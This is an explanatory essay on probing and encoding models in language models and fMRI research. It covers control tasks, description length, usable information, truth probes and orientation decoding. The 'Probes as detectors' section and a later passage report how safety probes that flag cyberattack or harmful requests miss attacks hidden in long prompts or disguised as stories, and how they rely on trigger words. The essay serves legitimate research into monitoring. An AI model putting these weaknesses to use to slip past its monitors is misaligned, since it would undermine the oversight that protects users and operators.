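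This happens because accuracy also depends on the format of the information. The network's final step is a linear classifier, so training pushes the last layer to make the categories linearly separable. The earlier layers gradually bring the information into that form. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference with a photograph of a lion and a hex dump of the same lion, the raw data written out as digits and letters. The hex dump contains more information, but a person would recognize the lion in time to escape only from the photograph. This is why researchers treat success with a linear decoder as a sign that information is explicit.

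Part of the improvement may come from later probes having more inputs. Alain and Bengio averaged each of ResNet-50's channels over the whole image before fitting the probes, so each probe received one number per channel, and the number of channels grows from 256 in the early layers to 2,048 in the last ones. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the error fell from 77 to 51 per cent across six successive points that all had 1,024 channels.

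Accuracy does not always rise with depth. In Li and Subramani's 2025 study of language models, linear probes for English inflection did well at every layer. A word's spelling often shows its inflection, so the information may already be explicit in the early layers. Consistently high accuracy shows that the information remains easy to decode across layers, but it does not show which layers use it.

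Above-chance accuracy also does not show that categories are fully separable. If a linear decoder is right 70 per cent of the time, the errors may come from noise in the measurements or from overlap between the patterns themselves. Kriegeskorte and Douglas note that researchers can rarely tell which unless accuracy is close to perfect.

### What the test data allow one to conclude

In the earlier example of cats and dogs, if the decoder is tested on new responses to the same two pictures, its success shows only that the pictures evoke different activity. Training on a hundred cats and a hundred dogs doesn't help much if the test uses the same two hundred pictures, because a linear decoder has a weight for every voxel or unit and can learn the particular pictures without finding anything the cats have in common. Kriegeskorte and Douglas would expect such a decoder to succeed even with activity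 from the retina.

If the decoder succeeds on pictures of other cats and dogs, that supports a claim about the categories, at least for similar pictures. It doesn't show what the decoder relies on, which might be the shape of the ears or the eyes. Kriegeskorte and Douglas suggest finding out by testing the original decoder on artificial pictures that contain only some of the differences between cats and dogs.

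A still harder test uses a different kind of picture, such as drawings for a decoder trained on photographs. If the decoder succeeds, the two kinds of picture evoke similar patterns for the same category, so the decoder can't be relying on something peculiar to photographs. Researchers have also used this approach to test whether imagining something evokes the same patterns as seeing it.

In the 2001 experiment by Haxby and colleagues, each meaningful category had 48 pictures and the twelve runs had room for about 144 presentations, so pictures must have recurred, and the even and odd runs probably shared many of them. The 96 per cent accuracy is therefore limited evidence about categories in general. To test whether the patterns reflected only brightness, contrast or similar properties of the photographs, the researchers reanalysed an earlier experiment that used photographs and line drawings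 of faces, houses and chairs. Patterns for the photographs identified the category of the drawings, and vice versa, in 96 per cent of comparisons. This rules out most explanations that depend on the style of the pictures, though a drawing of a chair still has much the same outline as a photograph of one.

To conclude that a decoder works across people or experimental protocols, researchers need to test it on people or protocols that were not in the training data. Varoquaux and Thirion describe a study by Poldrack and colleagues that combined eight fMRI experiments and used a decoder to predict which of 22 mental concepts were involved in a task. The decoder worked on people who were not in the training data. But the training and test data came from the same experimental protocols, so the decoder may have detected the protocols instead of the concepts.

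Some decoders produce an image of what a person saw rather than a label. Success with new images is impressive because so many answers are possible, but the quality of the picture can be misleading. Researchers often restrict the decoder to realistic images, for example with a model of what natural photographs look like. Fine detail may then come from this model and not from the brain, so Kriegeskorte and Douglas advise comparing the reconstruction with the stimulus.

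### Probes as detectors

AI companies also use probes to monitor their models for certain inputs, rather than to learn what a layer represents. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on a middle layer of Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. The model computes its activations anyway, so running a probe on them takes little extra computation. The researchers estimate that their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as having a language model check every request.

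The simplest of these probes is linear. It computes a weighted sum of the activations for each token (a word or part of a word), averages the sums over the prompt, and flags the prompt if the average exceeds a threshold. The choice of threshold depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. Kramár and colleagues counted a false alarm on an ordinary request as ten times as bad as a missed attack, because nearly all requests are harmless. They counted a false alarm on an innocent question about computer security as less serious than either of these mistakes.

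The linear probe missed 14 per cent of attacks in short prompts and 99 per cent of attacks in very long ones, which could run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. It averaged over so many tokens that the few that mattered had little effect on the result. The probe that the researchers selected averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average. It missed only 3 per cent of attacks in long prompts, but 42 per cent of attacks that another model had disguised as stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21 per cent of the disguised attacks when asked to classify the prompts itself.

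A detector only needs to be accurate on the inputs it will receive in use. A probe that recognises attacks by their vocabulary, rather than by anything like the concept of harm, is a problem only if attackers can change the vocabulary. Kramár and colleagues could therefore use complicated nonlinear probes, and even let an automated system search for better designs. In a scientific test, such a probe would make it harder to tell whether the layer already represented the feature or the probe computed it.

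A detector's failures are also poor evidence about what the model represents. One nonlinear design missed 88 per cent of the attacks in long prompts when its training data contained only shorter ones. After training on long prompts as well, the same design missed 1.3 per cent, so the activations had already contained the necessary information.

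## Why a probe can succeed when the feature is not represented

When a probe beats the baseline on held-out data, the activity carries information about the feature, but the feature may not be in a form that later layers could easily use. The probe may have learned the feature from the researcher's labels, relied on another property that usually goes with it, or exploited a peculiarity of the data set.

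### When the probe learns the task

Researchers train a probe on many labelled examples, so it can learn things that the network never learned. Suppose a layer's activity identifies each word and nothing more. A powerful probe could learn from the labels that "dog" is a noun and "eat" is a verb, and would then do well on new sentences containing the same words, even though the layer does not represent part of speech.

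Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They started with a collection of English text in which every word has one of 45 grammatical tags. For the *control task*, they gave each distinct word a random tag, drawn with roughly the same frequencies as the real ones. A word keeps its random tag wherever it appears, so "dog" might count as an adverb in every sentence. These tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe has to identify each word and memorise its tag. Most words in the held-out sentences also occur in the training sentences, so memorised tags are still correct there. The measure is

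selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, a 2018 language model with one layer that ignores context and two that use it. They compared a linear probe with probes that had one or two hidden layers. A hidden layer computes weighted sums of its inputs, replaces negative sums with zero, and passes the values on. The results for ELMo's first context-sensitive layer were as follows.

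| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |

The hidden layer adds 0.1 points on the real tags and more than 20 points on the random ones. With 1,024 inputs and 1,000 hidden units, the probe with one hidden layer has over a million weights, compared with about 46,000 for the linear probe, and can use them to memorise words. The 0.1-point gain is therefore poor evidence that ELMo holds extra grammatical information in a nonlinear form.

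Researchers can make a probe more selective by restricting it. When Hewitt and Liang cut the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, accuracy fell from 92.8 to 80.6 per cent on random tags but only from 97.3 to 97.2 per cent on real ones. Using less training data also increased selectivity on this task. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was the most popular restriction at the time, but it slightly lowered the selectivity of both probes with hidden layers.

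Hewitt and Liang did not conclude that researchers should always choose the most selective probe, because they saw signs in a harder task that simple probes miss some information about sentence structure. The task was to find the word that each word depends on grammatically, as a subject depends on its verb. The control version randomly assigned each word a fixed target, which was itself or the first or last word of the sentence. A probe with one hidden layer did slightly better on the control task than on the real one, at 93.0 against 92.3 per cent. But even after the researchers had tuned the probes for selectivity, the best nonlinear probe found more of the real connections than the simpler type, at 92.8 against 91.0 per cent.

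### What control accuracy measures

Selectivity can change the comparison between layers. Linear probes for grammatical category were 97.2 per cent accurate on ELMo's first context-sensitive layer, 96.6 per cent on its second, and 96.3 per cent on a version of the network with untrained layers on top of the same word-level input. The second layer barely beat the untrained version on accuracy but had the highest selectivity, at 31.4, compared with 26.0 for the first layer and 20.6 for the untrained version. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer and the untrained version, and that the probes there rely more on word identity.

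Subtracting selectivity from accuracy in these figures gives control accuracies of 71.2, 65.2 and 75.7 per cent for the same kind of probe. Control accuracy must therefore depend on how easily the activity identifies words, as well as on what the probe can memorise. This is a difficulty for the method, because Hewitt and Liang describe control tasks as ones that only the probe itself can learn.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that replaces the usual classifier with a prompt to the language model. The researchers' other tests suggested that this probe was selective. But it scored 74.48 per cent on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones, which made it the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure. The researchers then questioned the assumption that accuracy on random labels must come entirely from the probe.

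A control task also tests only for the shortcut it was built around. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that could use a different shortcut. They use a language model's internal state at some point in its written reasoning to predict whether copying that state into another run will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only how far along the state was. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. They scored the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 for one language model and 0.263 for another, so position alone can't explain the results.

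### The argument that better probes are always better

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the distinction between a probe that reads a feature and a probe that learns it. They took the purpose of probing to be estimating the mutual information between activity and feature. A probe gives a lower limit on this quantity:

I(A; F) ≥ H(F) − H_q(F | A)

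H_q(F | A) is the probe's loss on held-out data, measured as the average of −log₂ q, where q is the probability the probe gives to the correct label. In the English data, the uncertainty about a word's grammatical category was 3.61 bits. A probe on BERT reduced it to 0.23 bits, so the activity carries at least about 3.38 bits of information about the category. A probe with lower loss gives a higher, and so tighter, lower bound. To estimate mutual information, researchers should use the best probe they can find, however complex.

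Pimentel and colleagues also objected to control tasks directly. In a control task every word has a single tag, whereas in real English "love" can be a noun or a verb. The ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table that gives each known word its tag and every new word the most common tag, so probes that are bad at memorising score higher on selectivity. They saw no reason to penalise memorisation, since much of knowing a language is memorising its words.

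Pimentel and colleagues concluded that a perfect probe would teach researchers about language and nothing about the network. By the data processing inequality, the network's activity can't contain more information about a feature than the input sentence does. But two different sentences are extremely unlikely to produce exactly the same activity. If they never do, the sentence can in principle be worked out from the activity. BERT then contains exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, and researchers know this before running any experiment. The same would be true of an untrained network that gave every sentence its own activity.

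Their own measurements show why this account is incomplete. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed list of numbers regardless of context. In theory, BERT's activity contains at least as much information about grammatical category as fastText's numbers do, because it also determines which word it came from. But their estimate of this information was higher for BERT in only five of eleven languages, and in Turkish it was 0.13 bits lower. A probe has to learn from a limited number of examples, and in Turkish it learned the task better from fastText. The two sources differ in how easily a probe can extract the information, and mutual information does not reflect this difference.

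Pimentel and colleagues accepted that "ease of extraction" was a sensible thing to study, and urged researchers to define it. They are right that a stronger probe is better for showing only that information is present. But to show that a layer has made the information explicit, researchers also need a way to measure how much processing the probe still has to do.

### Counting the cost of the probe

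Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this work in bits. Imagine that Alice has the activity and the labels for a data set, and Bob has only the activity. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as short a message as possible. If both already had a good probe, she would only have to correct its uncertainty. A label to which the probe gives a probability of 0.5 costs one bit, and a label with a probability of 0.99 costs about 0.014 bits. But Bob doesn't have the probe, so the message has to convey that too. Its total length is

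L = L(probe) − Σ log₂ p(fᵢ | aᵢ)

where fᵢ is the label of word i, aᵢ is its activity, and p is the probability that the probe gives to that label. A probe that memorises thousands of words may predict the labels well, but describing it takes many bits.

The *variational code* calculates the cost of the probe from its weights. Alice and Bob agree in advance on a probability distribution α over possible weights, and training produces a new distribution β. The message length is

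L = KL(β ‖ α) − E_β[Σ log₂ p(fᵢ | aᵢ)]

KL(β ‖ α) measures how far the new distribution is from the old one, and E_β is an average over weights drawn from β. A weight that can vary without harming the predictions takes few bits to describe, because Alice doesn't have to specify it precisely.

The *online code* avoids sending the weights. Alice sends the first block of labels without a probe. She and Bob then train identical probes on that block, and she uses the probe to shorten the message for the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue. With K possible labels, t₁ words in the first block and S blocks in all, the length is

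L = t₁ log₂ K − Σⱼ log₂ pⱼ(labels in block j + 1)

where pⱼ is the probe trained on the first j blocks, and j runs from 1 to S − 1. The code is short if the probe learns quickly from few examples.

Suppose there are 1,000 words and four possible tags, and Alice sends the tags in blocks of 100, 400 and 500. The first block takes 2 bits per word, or 200 bits. If the tags are real, a probe trained on the first 100 words may have found a pattern, so that the second block needs only 0.5 bits per word and the last block 0.1. The total is 200 + 200 + 50 = 450 bits. If the tags are random, the first 100 words help only when the same words recur. If the second block then needs 1.5 bits per word and the last block 0.5, the total is 200 + 600 + 250 = 1,050 bits. The totals differ even if a probe trained on all the words would be equally accurate on both sets of tags.

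Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with a probe that had two hidden layers. On ELMo's context-free layer, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, 96.3 against 93.7 per cent. But the code lengths were shorter for the real tags. The variational code was 163 kilobits long for the real tags and 267 for the random ones, and the online code was 173 and 302. On the first context-sensitive layer, the variational code was more than five times as long for random tags as for real ones. They also tried ten probes of different sizes and depths on the context-free layer. Accuracy was higher for the random tags with eight of the probes, but the code was shorter for the real tags with all ten.

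Code length also distinguished trained from untrained networks more clearly than accuracy did. In another data set, probes for grammatical category were right 97.8 per cent of the time on a trained layer and 95.7 per cent on a random one, but the variational code was about 30 per cent longer for the random layer.

The method is still in use, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) is one example. It makes results less sensitive to the design of the probe, but researchers still have to choose a type of probe and, for the variational code, the initial distribution α. A short code shows only that this type of probe can learn the labels easily, which may not match what the network's later layers can do. It doesn't show which property of the activity made the labels easy to learn.

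### Information that a given reader can use

Usable information, also called V-information, measures only the information that a reader with limited computation can extract. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) motivates the idea with encrypted messages. An intercepted message can have high mutual information with an opponent's plans even if nobody could break the code in practice, because mutual information doesn't account for how much computation a reader would need.

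The researcher first chooses a family V of permitted predictors, such as all linear classifiers. The uncertainty that remains after the best member of the family has used the activity is

H_V(F | A) = min over q in V of the average of −log₂ q(f | a)

and the usable information is

I_V(A → F) = H_V(F) − H_V(F | A)

where H_V(F) is the uncertainty when the predictors receive no activity. If V contains every possible function, this becomes ordinary mutual information. Under suitable restrictions it becomes R².

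The measures differ in the earlier example, where two units each have a value of 1 or −1 and the values match exactly when a word is a noun. The mutual information between activity and category is one bit, but the usable information for linear classifiers is zero. Suppose the next layer multiplies the two values. The product is 1 for nouns and −1 for other words, so the usable information rises to one bit while the mutual information stays the same. Processing can therefore create usable information, which lets us say that a layer has done something useful with its input.

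Usable information also depends on the direction of prediction. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that I_V(A → F) and I_V(F → A) generally differ, whereas mutual information is the same in both directions. How well a probe predicts the feature from the activity therefore does not determine how well an encoding model predicts the activity from the feature.

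Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, use this theory to answer Pimentel and colleagues. They accept the argument about mutual information and conclude that estimating it was never the goal of probing. The choice of V is then a hypothesis about the form in which the network holds the feature. This makes Pimentel and colleagues' objection to arbitrary limits on probes much weaker, because the limit is part of the claim, and the researcher has to say, for example, that the feature is "linearly readable" instead of "present".

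This leaves open which family to choose, and Hewitt and colleagues deliberately don't recommend one. A linear family is reasonable for a claim about what a single later unit could read, but too narrow for a claim about what several layers could compute together. Usable information also doesn't account for how many examples a probe needs to find the best predictor. The online code measures this, so a researcher could reasonably report both measures.

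### When the probe reads a correlated feature

A probe can be simple, selective and accurate, and still rely on the wrong property. For example, a probe for grammatical category can rely on word identity. Suppose that 900 words in a 1,000-word text are words like "dog" or "the", whose category never varies in the text. The other 100 are words like "love" or "run", whose most common category is correct 70 per cent of the time. A rule that gives every word its most common category is right 900 + 70 = 970 times, or 97 per cent of the time. A probe that has learned this rule will therefore be 97 per cent accurate even if the layer only identifies words and contains no information about context.

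Real languages come close to this. In Pimentel and colleagues' English data, fastText's numbers for a word, which don't depend on context, were enough to reduce uncertainty about its category from 3.61 to 0.39 bits, or by 89 per cent. High accuracy therefore can't show that a network uses the sentence to determine a word's category.

Training a second probe on word identity alone and subtracting its accuracy can give a badly wrong estimate of what the layer adds when the layer and the baseline contain different parts of the feature. The subtraction is Perf(A) − Perf(C), where Perf is a probe's performance, A is the layer and C is the correlated property, here word identity. Suppose that ten units in the layer mark the 30 unusual cases in the text with their correct category and are zero for all other words, and that the layer contains nothing else. A probe on this layer gets the 30 unusual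 words right but has no information about the rest. If 40 per cent of the rest are nouns, it can label them all as nouns and be right about 42 per cent of the time overall. The word-identity probe is right 97 per cent of the time, so the subtraction gives 42 − 97 = −55 points, although the layer contains exactly the information that word identity lacks.

Hewitt and colleagues solve this with *conditional probing*. They give one probe both the activity and the correlated property, and the other probe the property with zeros in place of the activity:

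Perf([C, A]) − Perf([C, 0])

In the example, the combined probe is right every time and the other is right 97 per cent of the time, so the layer adds 3 points. With the probe's loss as the measure of performance, the method estimates the *conditional* usable information:

I_V(A → F | C) = H_V(F | C) − H_V(F | C, A)

Hewitt and colleagues used conditional probing to compare ELMo's layers again, with the context-free layer as C and linear classifiers as V. Subtraction gave 0.20 bits of information about grammatical category for the first context-sensitive layer and 0.16 bits for the second. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20 bits, so about half of the apparent gap between the layers came from the loss of information that the context-free layer already contained. In RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT, information about category seemed to decline in the later layers when measured by subtraction,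 but conditional probing showed that the part that depends on context lasts much deeper into the network. For the names of people and places, and for whether a sentence is positive or negative, both methods gave the same pattern across layers.

A positive result can occur even when the activity adds no information. Suppose C consists of the two units from the earlier example and A contains only their product. A linear probe gets nothing from C and one bit from A, so the conditional usable information is one bit, even though A is computed entirely from C. If V is linear, a similar effect could make a layer appear to use context when it has only changed the format of information about the word.

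A result of zero is also hard to interpret. Conditioning on word identity removes everything that word identity predicts, including the category of every unambiguous word. A network might represent "noun" explicitly for these words and pass it on to later layers, and conditional probing would still give a result of zero for them. The method also controls only for properties that the researcher has thought of. Encoding models can compare several correlated features at once, and researchers can sometimes avoid the problem by choosing stimuli in which the features aren't correlated.

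### When the probe reads a quirk of the data set

Some correlations exist only because of how researchers collected the data. Held-out data from the same collection contain the same correlations, so the usual practice of testing on them won't reveal the problem. A harder test uses data from a different source.

Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, did this for language proficiency. They used 6,049 essays by language learners, from nine collections in seven languages. Each essay had a rating on the standard European scale, from A1 for beginners to C2. They ran the essays through seven language models and trained five kinds of probe, both linear and nonlinear, to predict the rating. For comparison, they trained a classifier on only essay length, average sentence length and average word length.

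In the easier test, the held-out essays came from the same nine collections as the training essays. In the harder test, they came from a collection left out of training entirely. The score is a form of Cohen's kappa that counts large errors more than small ones. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The probes averaged 0.587 in the easier test and 0.379 in the harder one. Their lead over the classifier that used only lengths shrank from 0.141 to 0.043.

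The collections show how this could happen. Of the 806 Italian essays, only two were rated B2 or higher. In one of the English collections, all 488 essays answer the same question, and 373 were rated B2 or higher. A probe could do quite well by recognising the language or topic and predicting its usual levels. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan conclude that the probes learned properties of the collections instead of a general dimension of proficiency.

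This is a plausible explanation, but a drop in score on new data can have other causes. The collections also rated proficiency differently. Some averaged the judgements of three raters, one turned pairwise comparisons by 37 judges into levels, and another used the level of the student's course. Even a perfect measure of proficiency would lose some accuracy if "B2" meant different things in different collections. The reported average score of the classifier based on lengths also fell, by about 0.11, compared with 0.21 for the probes. The results show that these probes don't reliably detect proficiency across collections. They are weaker evidence that the models contain no general representation of it, because a probe trained on more varied data might find one.

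A similar worry applies to probes for harmful requests, since harmful and harmless requests usually contain different words. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) describes a 2026 study by Wang and colleagues, which found that probes for malicious inputs relied on trigger words and the phrasing of instructions. Simple classifiers that only counted words did as well as the probes, and both failed on new types of data.

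Tsatsos made the same comparison with prompts designed to prevent this shortcut. The XSTest collection contains 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts, with the same alarming words in both groups. "How can I kill a Python process?" is safe, and "How can I kill a person?" is not. He tested each probe on types of prompt absent from its training data. Across four language models, the probes' AUC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than the best text-only classifier's. On 2,474 prompts from other sources, it was 0.03 to 0.20 higher. The probes were therefore detecting more than the words. But they also flagged 29 to 42 per cent of a group of harmless prompts that sounded harmful, so part of what they detected was the appearance of harm.

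Comparing a probe with a text-only classifier is useful only if the classifier is simple. Pimentel and colleagues argue that the text contains all the information in the network's activity, so a sufficiently powerful text classifier could match any probe. If a classifier that only counts words matches the probe, the probe's accuracy gives no reason to think that the network represents anything more abstract than words. But equal accuracy doesn't prove that the probe relies on words, because two classifiers can reach the same accuracy in different ways.

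### The dispute over truth probes

Researchers have also trained probes to tell whether a language model is processing a true or false statement. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell did this in 2023 with labelled statements. Collin Burns and colleagues had already proposed a method that needs no labels. It searches for a direction in the model's activity for which the probabilities assigned to a statement and its negation add up to about one, as probabilities of truth should.

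Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested both methods in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023) and found that they failed to generalise in basic ways. For example, probes trained on ordinary statements did badly on the same statements with "not" added. Levinstein and Herrmann also objected on conceptual grounds that many properties behave like truth. A statement and its negation can't both be widely accepted, so a direction that tracks wide acceptance would also pass Burns and colleagues' test. Labels don't solve the problem if nearly all the true statements in the training data are also widely accepted.

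In *Truth is Universal* (2024), Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler offered an explanation for the failure with negation. They found two directions in the activity of several language models. One separates true from false statements whether or not they contain a negation. The other also separates them, but with the sides reversed for negated statements. Suppose both directions give 1 for a true affirmative statement and −1 for a false one. Both work equally well for a probe trained only on affirmative statements, so it might add them, giving 2 for true and −2 for false. For negated statements, the sum is 1 − 1 = 0 if true and −1 + 1 = 0 if false, so the probe can't distinguish them. Training on both kinds of statement lets a probe separate the two directions.

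This is a good answer to the failure with negation, and it shows that poor generalisation can come from narrow training data even when a more general direction exists. It doesn't answer the conceptual objection. To separate truth from wide acceptance, researchers need statements on which the two differ, such as common misconceptions, but the language model may also be wrong about many of those.

### Orientation decoding in the visual cortex

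Neuroscientists have had a comparable dispute about orientation, which the brain certainly represents. In V1, cells that prefer similar orientations lie together in columns much narrower than an fMRI voxel. The usual explanation of Kamitani and Tong's decoder is that it combined small biases in many voxels. If that is right, the decoder gave researchers indirect access to the pattern of columns.

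Jeremy Freeman and colleagues challenged this in *Orientation Decoding Depends on Maps, Not Columns* (2011). They found a much coarser pattern in human V1, in which a voxel's preferred orientation depends on which part of the visual field it responds to. A decoder could use this map to succeed without any information from the columns. Arjen Alink and colleagues replied in 2013 that decoding does not require such a map, because it also worked with images that had no single orientation throughout.

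In 2018 Zvi Roth, David Heeger and Elisha Merriam suggested that the coarse pattern might come from the stimuli. Experimenters usually show stripes inside a disc or ring, and the response near its edge depends on the angle between the stripes and the edge. In a model of V1 and in fMRI experiments, changing the edge changed the orientation that parts of V1 appeared to prefer. A decoder trained on such responses may therefore rely on an interaction between the stripes and their border, which varies with orientation but is weak evidence of the cells' preferences. Decoding accuracy alone can't distinguish among these explanations, because the decoder would succeed under all of them.

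## How an encoding model is built and what explained variance shows

Researchers can use encoding models to compare rival explanations such as those for orientation decoding. They write each explanation down as a set of features and see how well each set predicts the same activity. In their 2011 review, Naselaris and colleagues noted that every fMRI encoding model they knew of made its predictions in two steps:

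F = φ(S)

A ≈ FB

S is a table of raw stimuli, such as the brightness of every pixel in a series of photographs. The function φ turns each stimulus into features and is usually nonlinear. The researcher chooses φ in advance and uses it for every voxel, so fitting only estimates the linear weights B. Naselaris and colleagues call F a *linearizing feature space*, because φ performs the nonlinear transformation, leaving a linear relation between features and activity.

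The first step matters, for example, in modelling the primary visual cortex, V1, where many cells respond to stripes of a particular orientation regardless of exactly where the dark and light bars fall. Suppose we measure how well a photograph matches a striped template by multiplying the two pixel by pixel and adding up the results. Swapping black and white turns a match of 3 into −3, so a linear model would predict opposite changes in activity for two pictures that affect the cell equally. The usual solution is to add a second template with its stripes shifted by a quarter of a cycle, square both matches, add them and take the square root. Matches of 3 and 4 then give 5, and so do matches of −3 and −4. The result is the *contrast energy* at that place and orientation. In *Identifying natural images from human brain activity*, Kay, Naselaris and colleagues (2008) also tried a linear model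 of the raw matches, and it fitted very poorly.

How much φ must transform the stimulus depends on the part of the brain being modelled. Holdgraf and colleagues give an example from hearing. A linear model can predict the activity of auditory nerve fibres from the raw sound wave, but this works much less well for the inferior colliculus, a later stage of the auditory pathway, because the brain has already transformed the signal by then.

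With continuous stimuli such as speech or film, the model also has to allow for delay, since activity at one moment may reflect what happened some time before. Researchers therefore give each feature a separate weight for each of several delays:

A(t) ≈ Σⱼ Σᵢ Fᵢ(t − j) Bᵢⱼ

where Fᵢ(t − j) is the value of feature i at j time steps before t. This is still a linear model, with delayed copies of the features as extra columns of F.

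### The feature set as a hypothesis

A linear map can only weight the features and add them up, so if it predicts activity well, the features must already be close to the form in which the region's activity varies. A flexible nonlinear map could compute new features from the given ones, so its success would be much weaker evidence for the researcher's description of the stimulus. For this reason, Naselaris and colleagues treat the feature space as the hypothesis and test it by how accurately the model predicts held-out data.

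Many fMRI experiments let researchers test only one set of features. If the stimuli are faces and houses, chosen to see whether a region distinguishes them, the features are the two labels, and there is little basis for trying a different description. Photographs of natural scenes can be described by their edges, by the kind of scene they show, or by anything in between. Researchers can therefore test many hypotheses on one set of recordings, including some that nobody had thought of at the time of the experiment. However, features of natural scenes are correlated, which makes the analysis harder.

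### Ridge regression with many features

Rich descriptions need many weights. The final models of Kay and colleagues had 2,730 adjustable numbers per voxel, but the researchers had responses to only 1,750 photographs to fit them. With more weights than responses, least squares has no single answer, and most sets of weights that fit the training responses exactly would be overfitted.

Ridge regression deals with this by choosing the weights that minimise

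‖A − FB‖² + λ‖B‖²

where the first term is the sum of squared errors and the second is the penalty, λ times the sum of squared weights. The solution is the earlier ridge formula with A and F exchanged:

B = (FᵀF + λI)⁻¹FᵀA

If λ is zero, this is ordinary least squares. As λ grows, the weights shrink towards zero and the predictions move towards the voxel's average response.

The penalty also helps when two features are nearly identical. If a voxel's activity follows both, weights of 0.5 and 0.5 fit the training data about as well as weights of 51 and −50, because the large weights almost cancel. But if the first feature is 0.1 higher than the second in a new photograph, the large weights raise the prediction by 5.1 and the small ones by only 0.05. Ridge regression strongly favours the small weights, because their squares add up to 0.5 rather than 5,101. This makes the predictions more stable,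 but ridge regression also tends to spread weight across correlated features even if only one of them drives the voxel.

As with probes, researchers choose λ by testing several values on training data left out of the fit, a procedure called cross-validation. They often choose it separately for each voxel, since a noisy voxel needs a stronger penalty. FᵀF depends only on the stimuli, so they can compute it once and use it for thousands of voxels.

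Kay and colleagues also kept the weights small, but did so by stopping the fitting early. They started with all weights at zero, adjusted them in small steps to reduce the error, and stopped when the error on a separate fifth of the responses no longer fell.

### The noise ceiling

Even a model with the right features can't reach an R² of 1 on brain recordings, because the same photograph evokes a slightly different response each time a person sees it. The best possible model predicts the average response to each stimulus but not the variation around it, and its R² is called the *noise ceiling*.

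If σ²ₛ is the variance in a voxel's average responses to different stimuli, σ²ₙ is the variance between repeated responses to one stimulus, and the researcher tests the model on averages of n repetitions, then

ceiling = σ²ₛ / (σ²ₛ + σ²ₙ/n)

Suppose the signal variance σ²ₛ is 1 and the noise variance σ²ₙ is 4. The ceiling, which is the highest score any model could reach, is then 1/5, or 0.2, for single responses and 1/(1 + 4/13), or about 0.76, for averages of 13 responses. A score of 0.38 on the averages is about half of the ceiling, and a score of 0.19 on single responses is 95 per cent of it. A reader who didn't know the ceilings might take 0.38 for a poor result and 0.19 for a worse one.

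Researchers have to repeat at least some stimuli to estimate the ceiling. Holdgraf and colleagues describe comparing single responses with the average over repetitions, and warn that the ceiling can be hard to estimate.

Naselaris and colleagues define noise broadly, as any activity that is not reliably associated with the stimulus or task. It includes heat in the scanner and the effects of breathing, but also changes in attention, arousal and memory. If a region represented what a person happened to be thinking about, all of that activity would count as noise in an experiment with photographs. A model at the ceiling explains everything about the region's response to the stimuli, which may be only part of what the region does.

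### Identifying photographs from brain activity

The experiment by Kay and colleagues remains the standard example of the method. Two of the researchers lay in an fMRI scanner and looked at greyscale photographs of things such as animals, buildings, food and landscapes. Each photograph flashed on and off for one second, followed by three seconds of grey. The team fitted their models to the responses to 1,750 photographs, each shown twice, and tested them on the responses to another 120, each shown 13 times.

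They used *Gabor wavelets* as features. These are small patches of stripes that fade out at the edges, and they resemble the patterns that cells in V1 respond to. The wavelets came in five sizes. The largest covered the whole part of the image under study, and the four smaller sizes sat on grids of 2 by 2, 4 by 4, 8 by 8 and 16 by 16, with finer stripes at each step. At each of the resulting 341 positions, the researchers computed the contrast energy for eight orientations, which gives 2,728 features. Overall brightness and a constant bring the total to 2,730.

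The fitted weights describe which part of the visual field, which orientations and which stripe widths a voxel responds to. Before fitting these final models, the researchers used a simpler version without orientation to find voxels whose responses they could predict. The table shows the percentage of voxels whose test responses the simpler version predicted significantly better than chance.

| Area | All voxels, person 1 | All voxels, person 2 | Voxels with a strong signal, person 1 | Voxels with a strong signal, person 2 |
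|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 40 | 25 | 94 | 93 |
| V2 | 31 | 21 | 85 | 79 |
| V3 | 17 | 13 | 61 | 62 |

The model's success declined from V1 to V3 even among voxels with a strong signal, so noise probably doesn't fully explain the decline. Kay and colleagues suggest that Gabor wavelets are not the best description of what areas beyond V1 respond to. The model did poorly in V4, a still later area.

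The researchers then used the models to work out which photograph a person had seen. For each of the 120 test photographs, they predicted the activity of 500 voxels, mostly in V1. They compared each measured pattern with all 120 predictions and chose the photograph whose prediction correlated best with it. They correctly identified 110 photographs (92 per cent) for the first person and 86 (72 per cent) for the second. Guessing would be right 0.8 per cent of the time. When they used responses to a single presentation instead of the average of 13, accuracy was 51 and 32 per cent. Their estimate of the noise ceiling for identification suggested that the difference between the two people came from noise in the recordings.

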